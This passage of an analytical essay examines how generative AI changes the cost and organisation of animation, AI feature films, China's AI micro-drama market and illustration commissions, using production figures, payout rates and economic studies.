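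The animators therefore went back to animating, making a rough version of each performance in ordinary 2D or 3D software. A model then converted it into the finished painted style while following the movement, and an artist could set how closely the model followed. This removes much of the clean drawing, coloring and rendering but leaves the acting, the part that most needs an animator.

Keeping Ada's appearance consistent took separate work, because a general model hasn't been trained on pictures of her and draws a slightly different woman each time. The researchers fine-tuned their models, training them further on a few of the production designer's pictures. In Creative Bloq's interview, the director, Connie He, describes also painting abstract acrylics on paper for the models to learn from. The fine-tuned model learned rules that are hard to follow in 3D. Ada's bun and the puff of hair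 at the front must always show in the outline of her head, which no solid sculpture can do from every angle. The model changed the shapes smoothly as her head turned.

The team also spent time on repairs. The painted texture flickered, which suited the hair and backgrounds but spoiled the face, so He and a researcher steadied it with masks exported from the 3D software. Other tools let the artists regenerate one region of a shot, for instance to add a missing tuft of hair. Every final shot took more than one generation and several rounds of criticism.

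The team was still not small, with a crew of 45 according to its announcement, which veee reposted. Curtis (2026), the supervising animator, writes in *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* that he worked on the short for much of 2025. The crew was also inventing its tools, so a second film would presumably go faster. Curtis told Creative Bloq that painting the film by hand was technically possible but would probably take ten years. AI made possible a style that nobody would otherwise have paid for, much as a synthesizer provides string parts for a songwriter who can't afford string players.

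The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026 and went on to other festivals. A press report reposted by techyes (2026) praised the way it was made but called it "very much a commercial for Google's technology", and said the standard versions of Google's models would have given much less impressive results. Other animators can fine-tune models too, but few can ask a researcher to build them a new tool to fix a problem such as a flickering face.

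### A feature film in two weeks

Higgsfield, a San Francisco company that sells access to video models from several developers, claimed in 2026 that 15 people had made a 95-minute film, *Hell Grind*, in two weeks for $500,000. Screen Daily reports that the team consisted of directors, cinematographers and editors, most of them in Almaty, Kazakhstan. About $400,000 went on computing, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 hits Cannes with 95-minute AI film Hell Grind* (2026) reports that the main video model was Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

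The two weeks cover only what Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, called the execution phase. The filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years. In *The sheer hell of Hell Grind*, the critic Bleasdale was suspicious of the whole account after finding nobody credited for the film on the industry database IMDbPro.

Higgsfield's production figures make it believable that the film was made in two weeks. The team ran 16,181 generations to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 for each shot of about six seconds. Each generation was about 15 seconds long, so the team produced about 67 hours of footage and kept less than one percent. At the same rate, the whole film would need about 61,500 generations, or 290 a day for each of the 15 people. In a 12-hour day, each person would have about two and a half minutes per generation. Prompts often ran to 3,000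 words, so people must have reused most of the text and kept several generations running at once.

The more things that have to go right in a shot, the more attempts it takes. If the characters must look right, stand in the right places and do the right thing, and each of these happens one time in four, a usable shot takes 64 attempts on average. If an animator supplies a rough version that fixes the positions and the action, as on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, only the looks depend on chance and the average falls to four, though the rough version takes hours to make. Real attempts aren't this independent, and a director may reject a usable shot in the hope of a better one. Mashrabov compared the process to a slot machine and said that some shots with several characters still took hundreds of attempts.

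*Hell Grind* did not premiere at the Cannes Film Festival, although The Wall Street Journal reported that it would. The A.V. Club quotes a festival spokesperson saying it was not part of the official program and that outside companies had organized the event in the city. Barlow (2026), in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, saw it as Higgsfield's guest and enjoyed the fights but found the dialogue worse, citing a character who says "Cool!" when about to die. Barlow thought the film largely proved that AI can keep characters consistent for 90 minutes, but thought none of it looked real.

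Mashrabov's estimate that an ordinary version would cost $50 million therefore compares two quite different products. It also comes from a company that sells the cheaper method.

### Whether such films are animation

Until recently, the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, defined animation partly by how it was made. Its *Special Rules for the Animated Feature Film Award* (2024) required movement and performances made with a "frame-by-frame technique", and said that motion capture alone did not count. Someone who types a request for a 15-second clip does not set the frames, so the clip would not have met this definition.

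The current definition is looser. It requires that someone give characters or objects the illusion of life by creating movement for them "by any human means". Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026) found this too vague to decide whether the film in its title qualifies. The film is a science fiction feature whose images all came from generative AI, but it credits human crew members as animation leads, and the category's rules do not mention AI. There was also a precedent for leniency. The Academy had rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* because of its live-action footage, then changed its mind when the filmmakers showed that they had traced only a small part of that footage.

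In November 2026 the animation branch of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences turned down *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. The Academy's *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026) does not include it among the 38 features listed. The production company, Fable Studios, planned to appeal. Its chief executive, Edward Saatchi, still presents the film to theaters as animation because he thinks they are more comfortable with it when it is called that.

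*Hell Grind* has a weaker claim to being animation. Its cast is meant to pass for human, and Barlow kept trying to work out which famous actors they resembled. No camera recorded them, so the film isn't live action either, but if that made it animation, much of any film with heavy visual effects would be animation too. It is best described as AI-generated imitation live action. The jobs it did without were mainly those of actors, camera operators and set builders, so its budget is weak evidence of what AI would save on a cartoon.

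### A year of 60-hour weeks

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* took far more work than *Hell Grind*. Its director, Zack London, posts AI-generated shorts online as Gossip Goblin. He said about 31 people worked on the film and the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Human actors supplied all the voices, and people made the music.

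If all 31 had worked the whole year, they would have put in about 93,000 hours, more than twice the total for the hand-drawn feature in the earlier example. Many of them probably worked on it only briefly, but even a third of those 93,000 hours is 31,000, compared with 1,800 for 15 people working 60-hour weeks for two weeks. Evidently, a director with a tool that can produce a feature in two weeks may still choose to spend longer, using some of the time saved to make the film bigger and perhaps better. London said AI let the team do things that would be "prohibitively expensive" any other way.

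The film opened in Los Angeles on December 4, 2026, with a wide release scheduled for January 22, 2027, so its ticket sales are still to come. *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered* (Camp, 2026) reports mixed reviews. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) suggests that the film could test how receptive audiences are to AI-generated movies.

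### *Critterz* and the closing of Sora

*Critterz* is the clearest attempt at a conventional family cartoon. It began as a 2023 short with pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The short drew more than 100,000 views on YouTube, according to Kidscreen's *Vertigo Films and Native Foreign unveil Critterz* (2025). Some comments were scathing, and one viewer said that calling it garbage would be "an insult to garbage", according to Creative Bloq's *Will OpenAI's Critterz make or break AI filmmaking?*.

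Two production companies, Vertigo Films in London and Native Foreign in Los Angeles, decided to turn *Critterz* into a feature. They hired writers of *Paddington in Peru* and planned to start production in April 2025, according to Federation Studios' *Vertigo & Native Foreign Announce AI Animated Film* (2025). That September, OpenAI's backing became public. OpenAI supplied tools and computing power, and Vertigo's parent company, Federation, supplied the money. About 30 people were working on the film by then, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI-backed AI film ‘Critterz’ heads into production, targets Cannes premiere* (2025). The companies planned to finish it in nine months for less than $30 million, in time for Cannes in May 2026.

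In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, the video generator that the team used for sequences. The app shut down on April 26. *Critterz* missed its premiere, and the sales company showed some footage to buyers at the Cannes market instead. The Next Web's *Sora shutdown leaves Critterz at the Cannes market without its model* attributes the missed premiere only partly to the closure, which seems right. Software developers were due to keep access to Sora until September 24, and a film two months from its premiere should have had most of its shots, so the production may well have been late already.

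Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026) reported on May 22 that the producers were looking for another AI company and a distributor, and hoped to release the film in the first quarter of 2027. They do not appear to have announced either partner or an exact release date since. If they keep to that plan, *Critterz* will come out almost two years after production was meant to start, which is much longer than nine months but shorter than the three years The Next Web gives for a comparable traditional film.

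The next table compares *Critterz* with the other features, assuming that it and the typical studio film each run 90 minutes. The figures for the studio film are the "several years and $100 million-plus" that Cartoon Brew gives for a major Hollywood production.

| Film | People | Production time | Cost | Cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sita Sings the Blues* | One animator | About 5 years | $290,000 | $3,500 |
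| *Hell Grind* | 15 | 2 weeks, without the script | $500,000 | $5,300 |
| *Flow* | About 20 at a time | 5½ years | $3.7 million | $44,000 |
| *Critterz*, as planned | About 30 | 9 months | Up to $30 million | $333,000 |
| Major studio feature | Often hundreds | Several years | $100 million | $1.1 million |

After inflation, *Hell Grind* cost about as much per minute as the film Paley animated alone nearly 20 years earlier. AI saved years of work, but the costs were similar because computing is expensive and Paley's labor added little to her budget. *Critterz* had about eight times the budget of *Flow*. Wages and the kind of film each team wanted to make explain some of these differences, so the table can't isolate the effect of AI. It does show that a low budget depended at least as much on a modest style and a patient director as on the software.

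Ash Koosha's AI-generated feature *Dreams of Violets*, about the killing of Iranians, cost even less, at $2,000, presumably excluding any pay for Koosha. It played at Tribeca in 2026. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* called it an insult to filmmakers everywhere.

### A smaller studio or no studio

A lower F can let creators bypass a studio, but it can also lead the studio to employ fewer people while it still chooses, funds and owns the films.

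*Critterz* is an example of studios shrinking. Production companies picked the project, a parent company paid for it, and the producers went to Cannes to find a distributor. Even if everything had gone to plan, the film would not have bypassed any intermediary.

*Hell Grind* sounds more like a bypass, and one of its directors, Aitore Zholdaskali, describes it as one. His first traditional feature took ten years to get made. He said making a movie today is like making an album 20 years ago, when musicians needed investors and big studios, before the laptop "gave us Billie Eilish". But Eilish had a label, Interscope, and Zholdaskali had Higgsfield, which wanted a showcase for its product and provided the platform and publicity. A director without such a backer would have to find $400,000 for computing, twice what IFPI said a label spent on recording a typical new pop act in 2010.

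London came closest to the route that musicians took. He gained more than 1.5 million Instagram followers with his shorts before he made a feature, and no Hollywood studio produced it. *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the release follows the example of *Iron Lung*, a horror film that the YouTuber Mark Fischbach distributed himself. But London worked with a production company and a larger crew than the one that made *Flow*.

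If studios shrank, it would affect the people who now work at them most. Hollywood is already approving fewer animated projects and leaving artists out of work, according to Cartoon Brew's *2027 Animated Movies*, even though *Toy Story 5* and *The Super Mario Galaxy Movie* each took in at least $1 billion in 2026. Cartoon Brew also mentions the consolidation of studios and does not blame AI. Artists who lose their jobs could still use AI to make films that no studio would have approved.

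They are more likely to manage that with shorts than with features. At *Hell Grind*'s computing cost of about $4,200 a minute, a five-minute film would cost $21,000, or about $3,300 with ten attempts per shot instead of 64. Many amateurs could save up $3,300, but they would have to accept shots much closer to the model's first output.

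## China's AI micro-dramas as a market test

Short AI films are cheap enough for amateurs to attempt, and in China hundreds of thousands of people are trying to earn money from them. They make micro-dramas, serials that people watch mainly on phones, in episodes of a few minutes. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a 2026 hit, has about 1,000 episodes, each under two minutes.

At least 600 million people in China watch AI micro-dramas, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). *爆款漫剧走向全球市场，深圳AI剧漫剧上半年成绩突出* (黄, 2026) reports an estimate by DataEye, a Chinese research firm, that more than 500,000 people work on them or make them alone. DataEye based the estimate partly on visits to AI video tools' websites, so it may include people who only experiment. Even a fraction of that number would make this the largest trial so far of small teams making serial video with AI.

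Most of the statistics combine two formats. AI comic dramas, called manju in Chinese, look drawn or animated, while photorealistic AI dramas imitate live action with synthetic actors. The boom began with comic dramas in 2025. Caixin's *China’s Short-Drama Makers Rush to Ride AI Boom as Production Costs Plunge* (2026) describes how photorealistic series then took off once better video models appeared.

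Photorealistic series got 67 percent of plays in the first half of 2026, according to DataEye figures in DoNews' *WAIC论坛首发数据：AI漫剧市场今年将达400亿，增长138%背后是谁在赚钱* (2026). 3D comic dramas got 16 percent, 2D ones 8 percent and crude comedy cartoons 6 percent, so only about 30 percent of plays went to series that look like animation. These shares are rough because the article's figures are inconsistent. It reports 480 billion plays for photorealistic series, which would be 67 percent of about 716 billion, but it puts the total at 516 billion.

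### How a series earns money

Viewers pay for some series and watch others free with advertisements. Platforms share part of the revenue with the producers, and brands may pay to appear in the story. Many platforms also used to guarantee producers a minimum payment, much like an author's advance. *AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026) reports that many had withdrawn these guarantees by August 2026.

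Sources seem to disagree on how much platforms used to pay per view. Yicai Global's *Making Money From AI Comic Dramas Gets Harder as Platform Payouts Shrink* (2026) gives two very different past rates, one from unnamed insiders and one from the producer Chen Qi. 乐 and colleagues quote a third from a pseudonymous source in the film business.

| Source of the figure | Earlier payout per 10,000 views | Later payout |
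|---|---|---|
| Insiders, in Yicai Global | 30–100 yuan in late 2025 | 5–10 yuan |
| Chen Qi, in Yicai Global | 600–700 yuan | A few dozen yuan or less |
| Pseudonymous source, in 乐 and colleagues | 800–1,000 yuan | About 100 yuan |

The sources may have had different kinds of series in mind. *AI animated micro-dramas fuel new race among China's video platforms* (Xiao, undated), from earlier in the boom, quotes a producer on the earnings of series with 10 million views. A paid one made a net profit of 200,000 to 300,000 yuan (a yuan is worth about 15 US cents), or 200 to 300 yuan per 10,000 views, while a free one brought in about 100 yuan per 10,000. Guarantees could explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang Hansheng, who leads the team behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, rejects all such figures. He says in *《持械入宋》总策划：“草台班子”如何做出爆款短剧？* (袁, 2026) that no standard rate exists and that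 people are guessing.

The sources do agree on the direction. Each comparison in the table implies a fall of very roughly 90 percent.

### More than half a million titles

In early November the head of China's broadcast regulator said that about 550,000 micro-dramas had come out in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times as many as in all of 2025. More than 94 percent were AI dramas. Xu (2026) calculates in *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* that the total comes to about 1,800 new titles a day.

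An industry association, the China Netcasting Services Association, has published a much lower AI share for part of the same period.

| Period | New titles | AI titles | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 128,000 | 122,000 | 95% |
| Second quarter | 239,000 | 153,000 | 64% |
| First half | 367,000 | 275,000 | 75% |

Xu shows that these numbers are inconsistent with the regulator's. Even if every title released after June had been an AI drama, the share for the ten months would be only about 83 percent. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify comic dramas differently, though neither seems to have published a definition.

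Another count supports this explanation. Beijing Review's *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (2026) describes the other 86,000 titles from the second quarter as live action. But 乐 and colleagues report that live-action releases fell from 1,934 a month at the start of the year to 1,629 in June, or between 5,000 and 6,000 a quarter. That is consistent with the 6,000 non-AI titles in the first quarter but far below 86,000. Most of the 86,000 were probably comic dramas, and it is unlikely that people animated that many series by hand in three months. The regulator's 94 percent is therefore probably closer to the truth.

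Live-action releases fell about 16 percent in half a year as AI replaced the work of film crews and actors. At Hengdian, China's best-known film lot, many live-action crews could not start shooting in the first half of 2026, and many micro-drama actors had no parts.

### Hits from outside the industry

*Armed into the Song Dynasty* is the best evidence for the comparison with bedroom musicians. None of the six people who made it had film training. One had driven for a ride-hailing service, another delivered goods in a small truck, and a third, the mother of a young child, ran a barbecue stall in the evenings and worked on the series after midnight. The series follows five modern soldiers who land in 12th-century China with a limited supply of bullets and fuel. The first season came out on August 21, and ten seasons were out by early November.

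Xinhua puts views of the AI short drama *持械入宋* at more than 4 billion, while the producers claim 12 billion across all platforms. 紫牛新闻's *个体户、宝妈、网约车司机……6个普通人是如何做出爆款AI短剧《持械入宋》的？* (2026) reports that the producers spent nothing on promotion. The first season attracted little attention, but the audience grew through recommendations.

Each of the six took a block of episodes from script to final edit at home, using a shared library of faces, sets and props to keep the characters looking the same throughout. An ordinary shot took about three attempts and a battle scene often more than ten, according to 凤凰网科技's *对话120亿播放《持械入宋》主创，6人团队有“宝妈、前货车司机”，火了之后最怕被神话* (2026). According to 中国宁波网's *《持械入宋》主创的确有网约车司机、宝妈 但剧组说光靠AI并不能制造爆款* (2026), the members received no salary and split the income based on their role and how many minutes of their footage the series used. They therefore carried the financial risk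 themselves.

The six, though, belonged to a group of more than 30 people who had spent over a year learning the tools, at first by making clips a few seconds long for other companies. Zhang, who is 54, started in March 2025 with a 1,000-yuan online course and studied for more than ten hours a day. He worries that newspaper stories about a truck driver and a mother will persuade people that a course and some software are enough.

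Like *Hell Grind*, the series is photorealistic, so it is weak evidence about animation. Its story came from a web novel that Zhang chose before the novel was widely known, which is what an editor or a talent scout does.

Press reports put the team's return at more than 10 million yuan. Zhang said it had not reached that level, although some payments were still to come. Zhang's denial is believable because, at 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views, 12 billion views would bring in 6 to 12 million yuan and 4 billion would bring in 2 to 4 million.

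One person, also without film training, made *Guixu*, a science fiction series released in May. It has 12 episodes of about eight minutes each, cost about 200,000 yuan and passed 100 million views. Computing cost about 2,000 yuan a minute, or about 192,000 yuan in total, so the budget left almost nothing to pay for the maker's time.

An office worker known as A Yan spent a month and just over 10,000 yuan on a series about the Monkey King and other figures from Chinese legend, and gained about a million followers within two weeks of its release. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, offered an exclusive contract that roughly covered the costs, and advertisers followed. A Yan reports earning several times an office salary each month, but much of that income depends on the contract and the advertisers.

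According to 罗 (2026), in *上半年国内AI剧漫剧用户规模破6亿 爆款内容向中小微工作室转移*, DataEye sees hits moving from large companies to small studios and gives examples from two small cities in Guizhou and Sichuan. Large producers haven't disappeared. The most prolific company in DoNews' figures had 91 series with a combined 3.9 billion plays, fewer than either play count for *Armed into the Song Dynasty* alone.

### How many views pay for a series

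DataEye counted 221,900 new AI dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2026. About 2,900 of them, or 1.3 percent, reached 50 million views, which DataEye treats as the break-even point for a series. Some 5.8 percent passed 10 million views, and 0.47 percent passed 100 million.

Xinhua concludes that the other 98.7 percent lost money. But DataEye measured views, not profits, and the audience that a series needs depends on what it cost and what the platform pays:

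views needed = 10,000 × cost ÷ payout per 10,000 views

The table applies this to *Guixu* and to two series in Yicai Global's article. One is a 20-minute comic drama in 12 episodes that a creator made alone for 1,715 yuan. The other is a typical 100-minute premium series, which costs roughly 100,000 yuan at the current rate of 800 to 1,500 yuan a minute.

| Series | Cost | Views needed at 100 yuan | At 10 yuan | At 5 yuan |
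|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo comic drama | 1,715 yuan | 171,500 | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Premium series | 100,000 yuan | 10 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| *Guixu* | 200,000 yuan | 20 million | 200 million | 400 million |

At the rates of late 2026, a 100,000-yuan series needs 100 to 200 million views to recover its cost. The usual benchmark of 50 million views is therefore too low for premium series, since it would bring in only 25,000 to 50,000 yuan. At most one series in 200 reached 100 million views. At these rates, *Guixu* would recover no more than half its cost from 100 million views, though it may have earned more per view when it came out in May.

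The benchmark is too high for very cheap series, which need only a few million views, and for any series with income from brands or paying viewers. But the solo creator still fell far short. The comic drama came out in September and had earned 19.64 yuan by the end of the month, which at 5 to 10 yuan per 10,000 views means roughly 20,000 to 39,000 views. Later payments raised the total to a few dozen yuan.

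The 50 million figure may come from confusing two measures. Chen Qi said that a series now needs 50 million "popularity points" to break even, up from 40 million, and Yicai Global equates this with DataEye's threshold of 50 million views. Popularity points are an index, not a count of views. The most popular season of *Armed into the Song Dynasty* peaked at about 82 million points on ByteDance's drama app Hongguo, although its seasons averaged hundreds of millions of views.

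Costs have risen while payouts have fallen. Computing for one episode used to cost 17 yuan and now costs 80 to 100, according to Yicai Global. Chen told 乐 and colleagues that the full cost of a minute had risen from 1,000 yuan to 3,000 or even 5,000. But other people in the business put it at 800 to 1,500 yuan in November. Higher standards probably explain part of both the increase and the disagreement. If a series costs twice as much to make and the payout per view falls by nine-tenths, it needs 20 times as many views to cover its costs.

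DoNews reports that average plays per series rose from 789,000 in January to 4.1 million in June, but this doesn't show that the typical series is doing better. The June figure equals all plays in June, 155.8 billion, divided by the 37,700 series released that month. Those plays include plays of series from earlier months, so the average would have risen even if no new series found a larger audience than before.

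### Buying an audience

Many producers and distributors pay platforms to show clips of a series to more people. They start with a small amount and spend more if each yuan of advertising brings back more than one yuan. Yicai's reporters define a hit as a series that passes this test on a large scale. By that standard, fewer than one AI comic drama in 1,000 is a hit. This is one of the few success rates available for comic dramas alone. 乐 and colleagues put the hit rate for AI dramas as a whole at 0.47 percent, but that is also the share that passed 100 million views, so they may have confused the two measures.

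Spending on advertising for AI dramas fell to about 150 million yuan a day in the spring of 2026 and then to 130 million. A year at the lower rate would cost 47 billion yuan, more than the 40 billion that DataEye forecasts for the entire AI drama market in 2026. The forecast may include advertising, or the two figures may cover different things. Either way, promotion seems to take a large part of the money.

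Zhang's team had no advertising costs, which makes its success unusual as well as profitable. A new series without advertising relies on a platform's recommendations, as do thousands of others. When a story succeeds, other companies quickly copy its plot and change the names, and the copies compete with it for the same viewers.

### Failure in live action

Live-action micro-dramas usually lose money too. Xiao reports that only about 20 percent break even and a modest hit needs roughly 40 million views. By these figures, an AI series is about one-fifteenth as likely to recover its costs as a live-action one.

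However, each failure costs much less than it would in live action. Xu cites a column that puts the cost of making a 100-minute series at 50,000 to 100,000 yuan with AI, compared with 500,000 to 1 million yuan in live action.

| | Live action | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of breaking even | 20% | 1.3% |
| Series made for each one that breaks even | 5 | 77 |
| Cost of making them | 2.5–5 million yuan | 3.8–7.7 million yuan |

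The AI industry may therefore spend as much as live-action producers, or more, for each series that pays for itself. This estimate probably overstates the cost of AI, because many of the 221,900 series cost far less than 50,000 yuan. Live-action producers also had to persuade someone to invest, which would have stopped many of the weakest projects. Anyone can release an AI series, so a closer comparison is self-released music, where most artists have tiny audiences.

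Low costs also let small teams spread their risk across many series, as publishers do. If each series has a 1.3 percent chance of breaking even and the outcomes are independent, a team needs to make 53 for a 50 percent chance that at least one does. An amateur working alone will rarely make that many. At its peak, Zhang's group had five crews making about 20 series a month in total, so it could have made 53 in under three months. Zhang considered many of those series filler that kept the members paid while they practiced. The group has since cut its output to fewer than ten a month, because working faster had not made the series better.

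### How much of the viewing went to AI

In early 2026, AI dramas made up nearly all releases but drew very little of the viewing. Their share of "core plays" in the first quarter was 4 percent, according to a figure attributed to the China Netcasting Services Association. Xu could not find the original guide or a definition of core plays, and treats the figure as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

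DataEye's figures for the Spring Festival holiday support the same conclusion. There were 50 AI series for every live-action one, but live-action series drew 25 times as many plays in total. AI series therefore received just under 4 percent of plays, and the average live-action series received about 1,250 times as many plays as the average AI series. AI books did much better, at about 12 percent.

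The 4 percent is out of date, though. All ten of the most-watched series on Hongguo were live action on March 19, but only four were by July 20. June accounted for 30 percent of the plays that AI dramas received on Douyin in the first half of the year. A top ten covers only the biggest hits, so AI's share of all viewing in late 2026 remains unclear.

### An AI feature in 6,900 cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science fiction film, opened across China on October 23, 2026. Its producer, Bona Film Group, is an established studio that first wanted to make the film in live action but found the big scenes too expensive. AI generated every image. The film is licensed as animation, although its characters look almost real.

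Nearly 100 people worked on the AI film *三星堆未来往事*, which cost on the order of 10 million yuan (石, *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？*, 2026). The makers estimate that filming it conventionally would have cost 800 to 900 million yuan (荔枝新闻, *AI电影三星堆未来往事票房遇冷，降本不等于创收*, 2026).

On the first day, 6,901 cinemas showed the film and filled 0.9 percent of their seats (毕, *首部AI院线电影票房遇冷，制片方AI业务毛利率却高达96.8%*, 2026). Two days later, the average screening had 1.1 viewers (财联社, *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房*, 2026). By November 11 the film had taken 1.8 million yuan. Early figures gave the producer about 34 percent of the takings, which would be roughly 600,000 yuan, or 6 percent of a 10-million-yuan budget.

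Bona already had distribution, so a lack of access to cinemas can't explain the film's failure. The saving of about 800 million yuan is partly hypothetical, because Bona had decided not to make the expensive version. One failed film can't show that audiences reject AI features in general, since plenty of conventional films fail too. Bona calls the film an experiment and has another AI feature in production.

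### The rules of 2026

China's first departmental regulation specifically for micro-dramas took effect on September 1. It sets different levels of registration and review before release. AI dramas must carry a label, and producers need explicit consent to use a person's face or voice.

By mid-September the regulator had removed 68,000 micro-dramas that year for breaking the rules, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Micro-Drama Output Soars Past 2025 Total as AI Production Booms* (2026). That equals 16 percent of all titles released through August. AI-generated titles made up more than 90 percent of both the removals and the new releases, so these figures don't show that AI dramas broke the rules more often.

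In November an official told platforms to have a person review every title before release and summed up the policy as supporting live action and regulating AI. If 1,800 titles a day last 100 minutes each, watching them takes 3,000 hours, which is a day's work for 375 people on eight-hour shifts. A large platform can afford that, but the rule still puts a gatekeeper between creators and the public, which American self-publishing doesn't have. Even Zhang's team had to revise parts of its 11th season that did not meet the review standards. The regulator also began a two-month campaign against vulgar and formulaic micro-dramas.

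Some platforms have begun to finance AI series. Hongguo pays 30 to 100 percent of the budget of projects it selects, according to *一支“没有外挂”的穿越小队，如何把AI短剧打回内容战场* (任, 2026). It has backed nearly 150 live-action series since late 2024 and nearly 20 AI series since mid-2026.

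## Illustration and who is being bypassed

An illustrator with a drawing tablet could finish a picture in a few days and post it online the same evening, without a crew, a platform's advance or a review board. Pictures were therefore cheap to make and distribute long before image generators. Much of the trade's income came from commissions. Publishers paid for covers, game companies for characters and advertisers for posters, and these clients brought the pictures to the public.

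Cheap recording helped musicians do without a label, whereas an image generator lets a publisher or game company do without the illustrator it would have commissioned. The illustrator is a creator whose fee is part of the company's F, and the generator reduces that cost. No intermediary has been bypassed, because the company still selects, funds and sells the product.

### Selling pictures before image generators

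Some illustrators did sell directly to the public. Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, opened in 2007 and had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, describe how illustrators earn money there. Looking at pictures is free, but fans can pay a monthly fee for extra ones or commission a drawing, and Pixiv keeps 10 percent. Illustrators also use the site to advertise printed books. Most don't try to earn anything. Only 2.3 percent of those active before October 2022 linked to a commercial website in more than half of their posts.

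On stock image sites, by contrast, the artist makes a picture first and hopes that somebody will need it. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) examines a large site where buyers pay a monthly subscription and the artist receives 33 percent of the price per image. If a $30 plan covers ten images, the artist makes about $1 each time a subscriber uses their image.

Few illustrators were well paid even then. According to CREATe, a copyright research center at the University of Glasgow, the median self-employed income of British visual artists fell by 47.5 percent in real terms between 2010 and 2023, to £12,500. Good image generators existed for only about the last year of that period, so they can't have caused most of the fall.

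### When the fee is somebody else's cost

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) estimates that a design from a human designer in India costs 150 to 3,000 rupees (100 rupees is a little over a dollar). A standard image from Adobe's generator, Firefly, costs less than half a rupee. Even a client who needs 64 attempts would spend only about 30 rupees, plus the time to look through them. The human price is a rough guess, since one website quotes hourly rates of 300 to 2,000 rupees on one page and up to 12,000 on another.

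Suppose a self-published picture book needs 16 illustrations. An illustrator charges $150 for each, or $2,400 in total, and the writer makes $3 a copy. The writer must sell 800 copies to pay for the pictures. If the writer instead uses an image generator for a month at $25, selling nine copies covers the cost.

A writer who expects to sell 2,000 copies would have hired the illustrator and may now decide not to, in which case the illustrator loses $2,400. A writer who expects to sell 200 would never have hired anyone. Generated pictures allow that book to come out when it otherwise wouldn't have, and no illustrator loses a commission. Synthesizers affected string players in the same two ways. The overall effect on illustrators depends on how many writers are of each kind, which differs from one market to another.

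### Cheaper commissions on Mihuashi

The most hopeful evidence comes from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where clients post a description and a price range, artists apply, and the client picks one. The site takes 5 percent. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) measures how a leaked image generator affected this market. The American company behind NovelAI released the generator, which was trained on anime pictures, on October 3, 2022. Three days later hackers stole and leaked the model, and people in China, who had had little access to such tools, could suddenly run it for free.

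The leaked model was good at *tachie*, full-length drawings of a standing character, but poor at elaborate wallpapers. Zhang and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare how the two categories changed after the leak, drawing on data from 197,068 orders of all kinds from January 2022 to February 2023. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both categories equally, such as the start of a school term.

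Their abstract reports that prices fell 64 percent while orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent. These can't all be ordinary percentages. With prices at 0.36 of their old level and orders at 2.21 times theirs, revenue would have fallen by 20 percent. The three numbers are changes in logarithms, and a change of b in the logarithm is a percentage change of

100 × (e^b − 1)

| | Change in logarithm | Percentage change |
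|---|---|---|
| Average price | −0.643 | −47% |
| Orders | +1.21 | +235% |
| Revenue | +0.567 | +76% |

The average price therefore fell by about half and the number of orders more than tripled. Total revenue rose, but an artist who used to live on ten pictures a month would have needed to sell 19 at the new average price. Only artists who could work faster or had been short of orders would have benefited.

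Most of the growth came from personal orders, for pictures that the client may not use commercially. Personal orders rose about 19-fold by the same conversion, from a small base, while their average price fell 63 percent. Commercial orders rose 48 percent and their price fell 9 percent. The new clients were mostly people who wanted a cheap picture of a character, and businesses were still commissioning artists there.

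Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with AI did not take over the market. But the data cover less than five months after the leak, and new artists need time to build a reputation. The data also don't show who used AI, so established artists may have used the leaked model for some of these orders.

The estimates are less precise than they appear from the reported margins of error. Some of those margins are around a quadrillionth, because the estimates compare only two categories, too few to calculate the margins properly. The "price" is the bottom of the range a client posted, and only about a third of orders ended in a finished picture. However, the results are similar for completed orders alone, with prices down 39 percent and revenue up 97 percent.

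### Stock images with and without AI

Goldberg and Lam could see which pictures involved AI because the site they studied required artists to label AI images when it began accepting them in December 2022. The site still banned AI images from "editorial" content, such as pictures of real brands. The economists compared 1,445 search terms such as "tennis ball" with 395 brand names, where AI images were mostly absent.

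The newest estimates, in Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, are considerably larger than those of 2025 for both new images and sales.

| Change after the site accepted AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

The whole market grew, as it did on Mihuashi, but total sales by artists who worked without AI fell sharply. The number of these artists fell by about the same proportion, so those who remained each sold roughly as much as before. Some of the others may have switched to AI instead of leaving the market. Goldberg also finds a small rise in the quality of non-AI images, which suggests that the weaker artists gave up.

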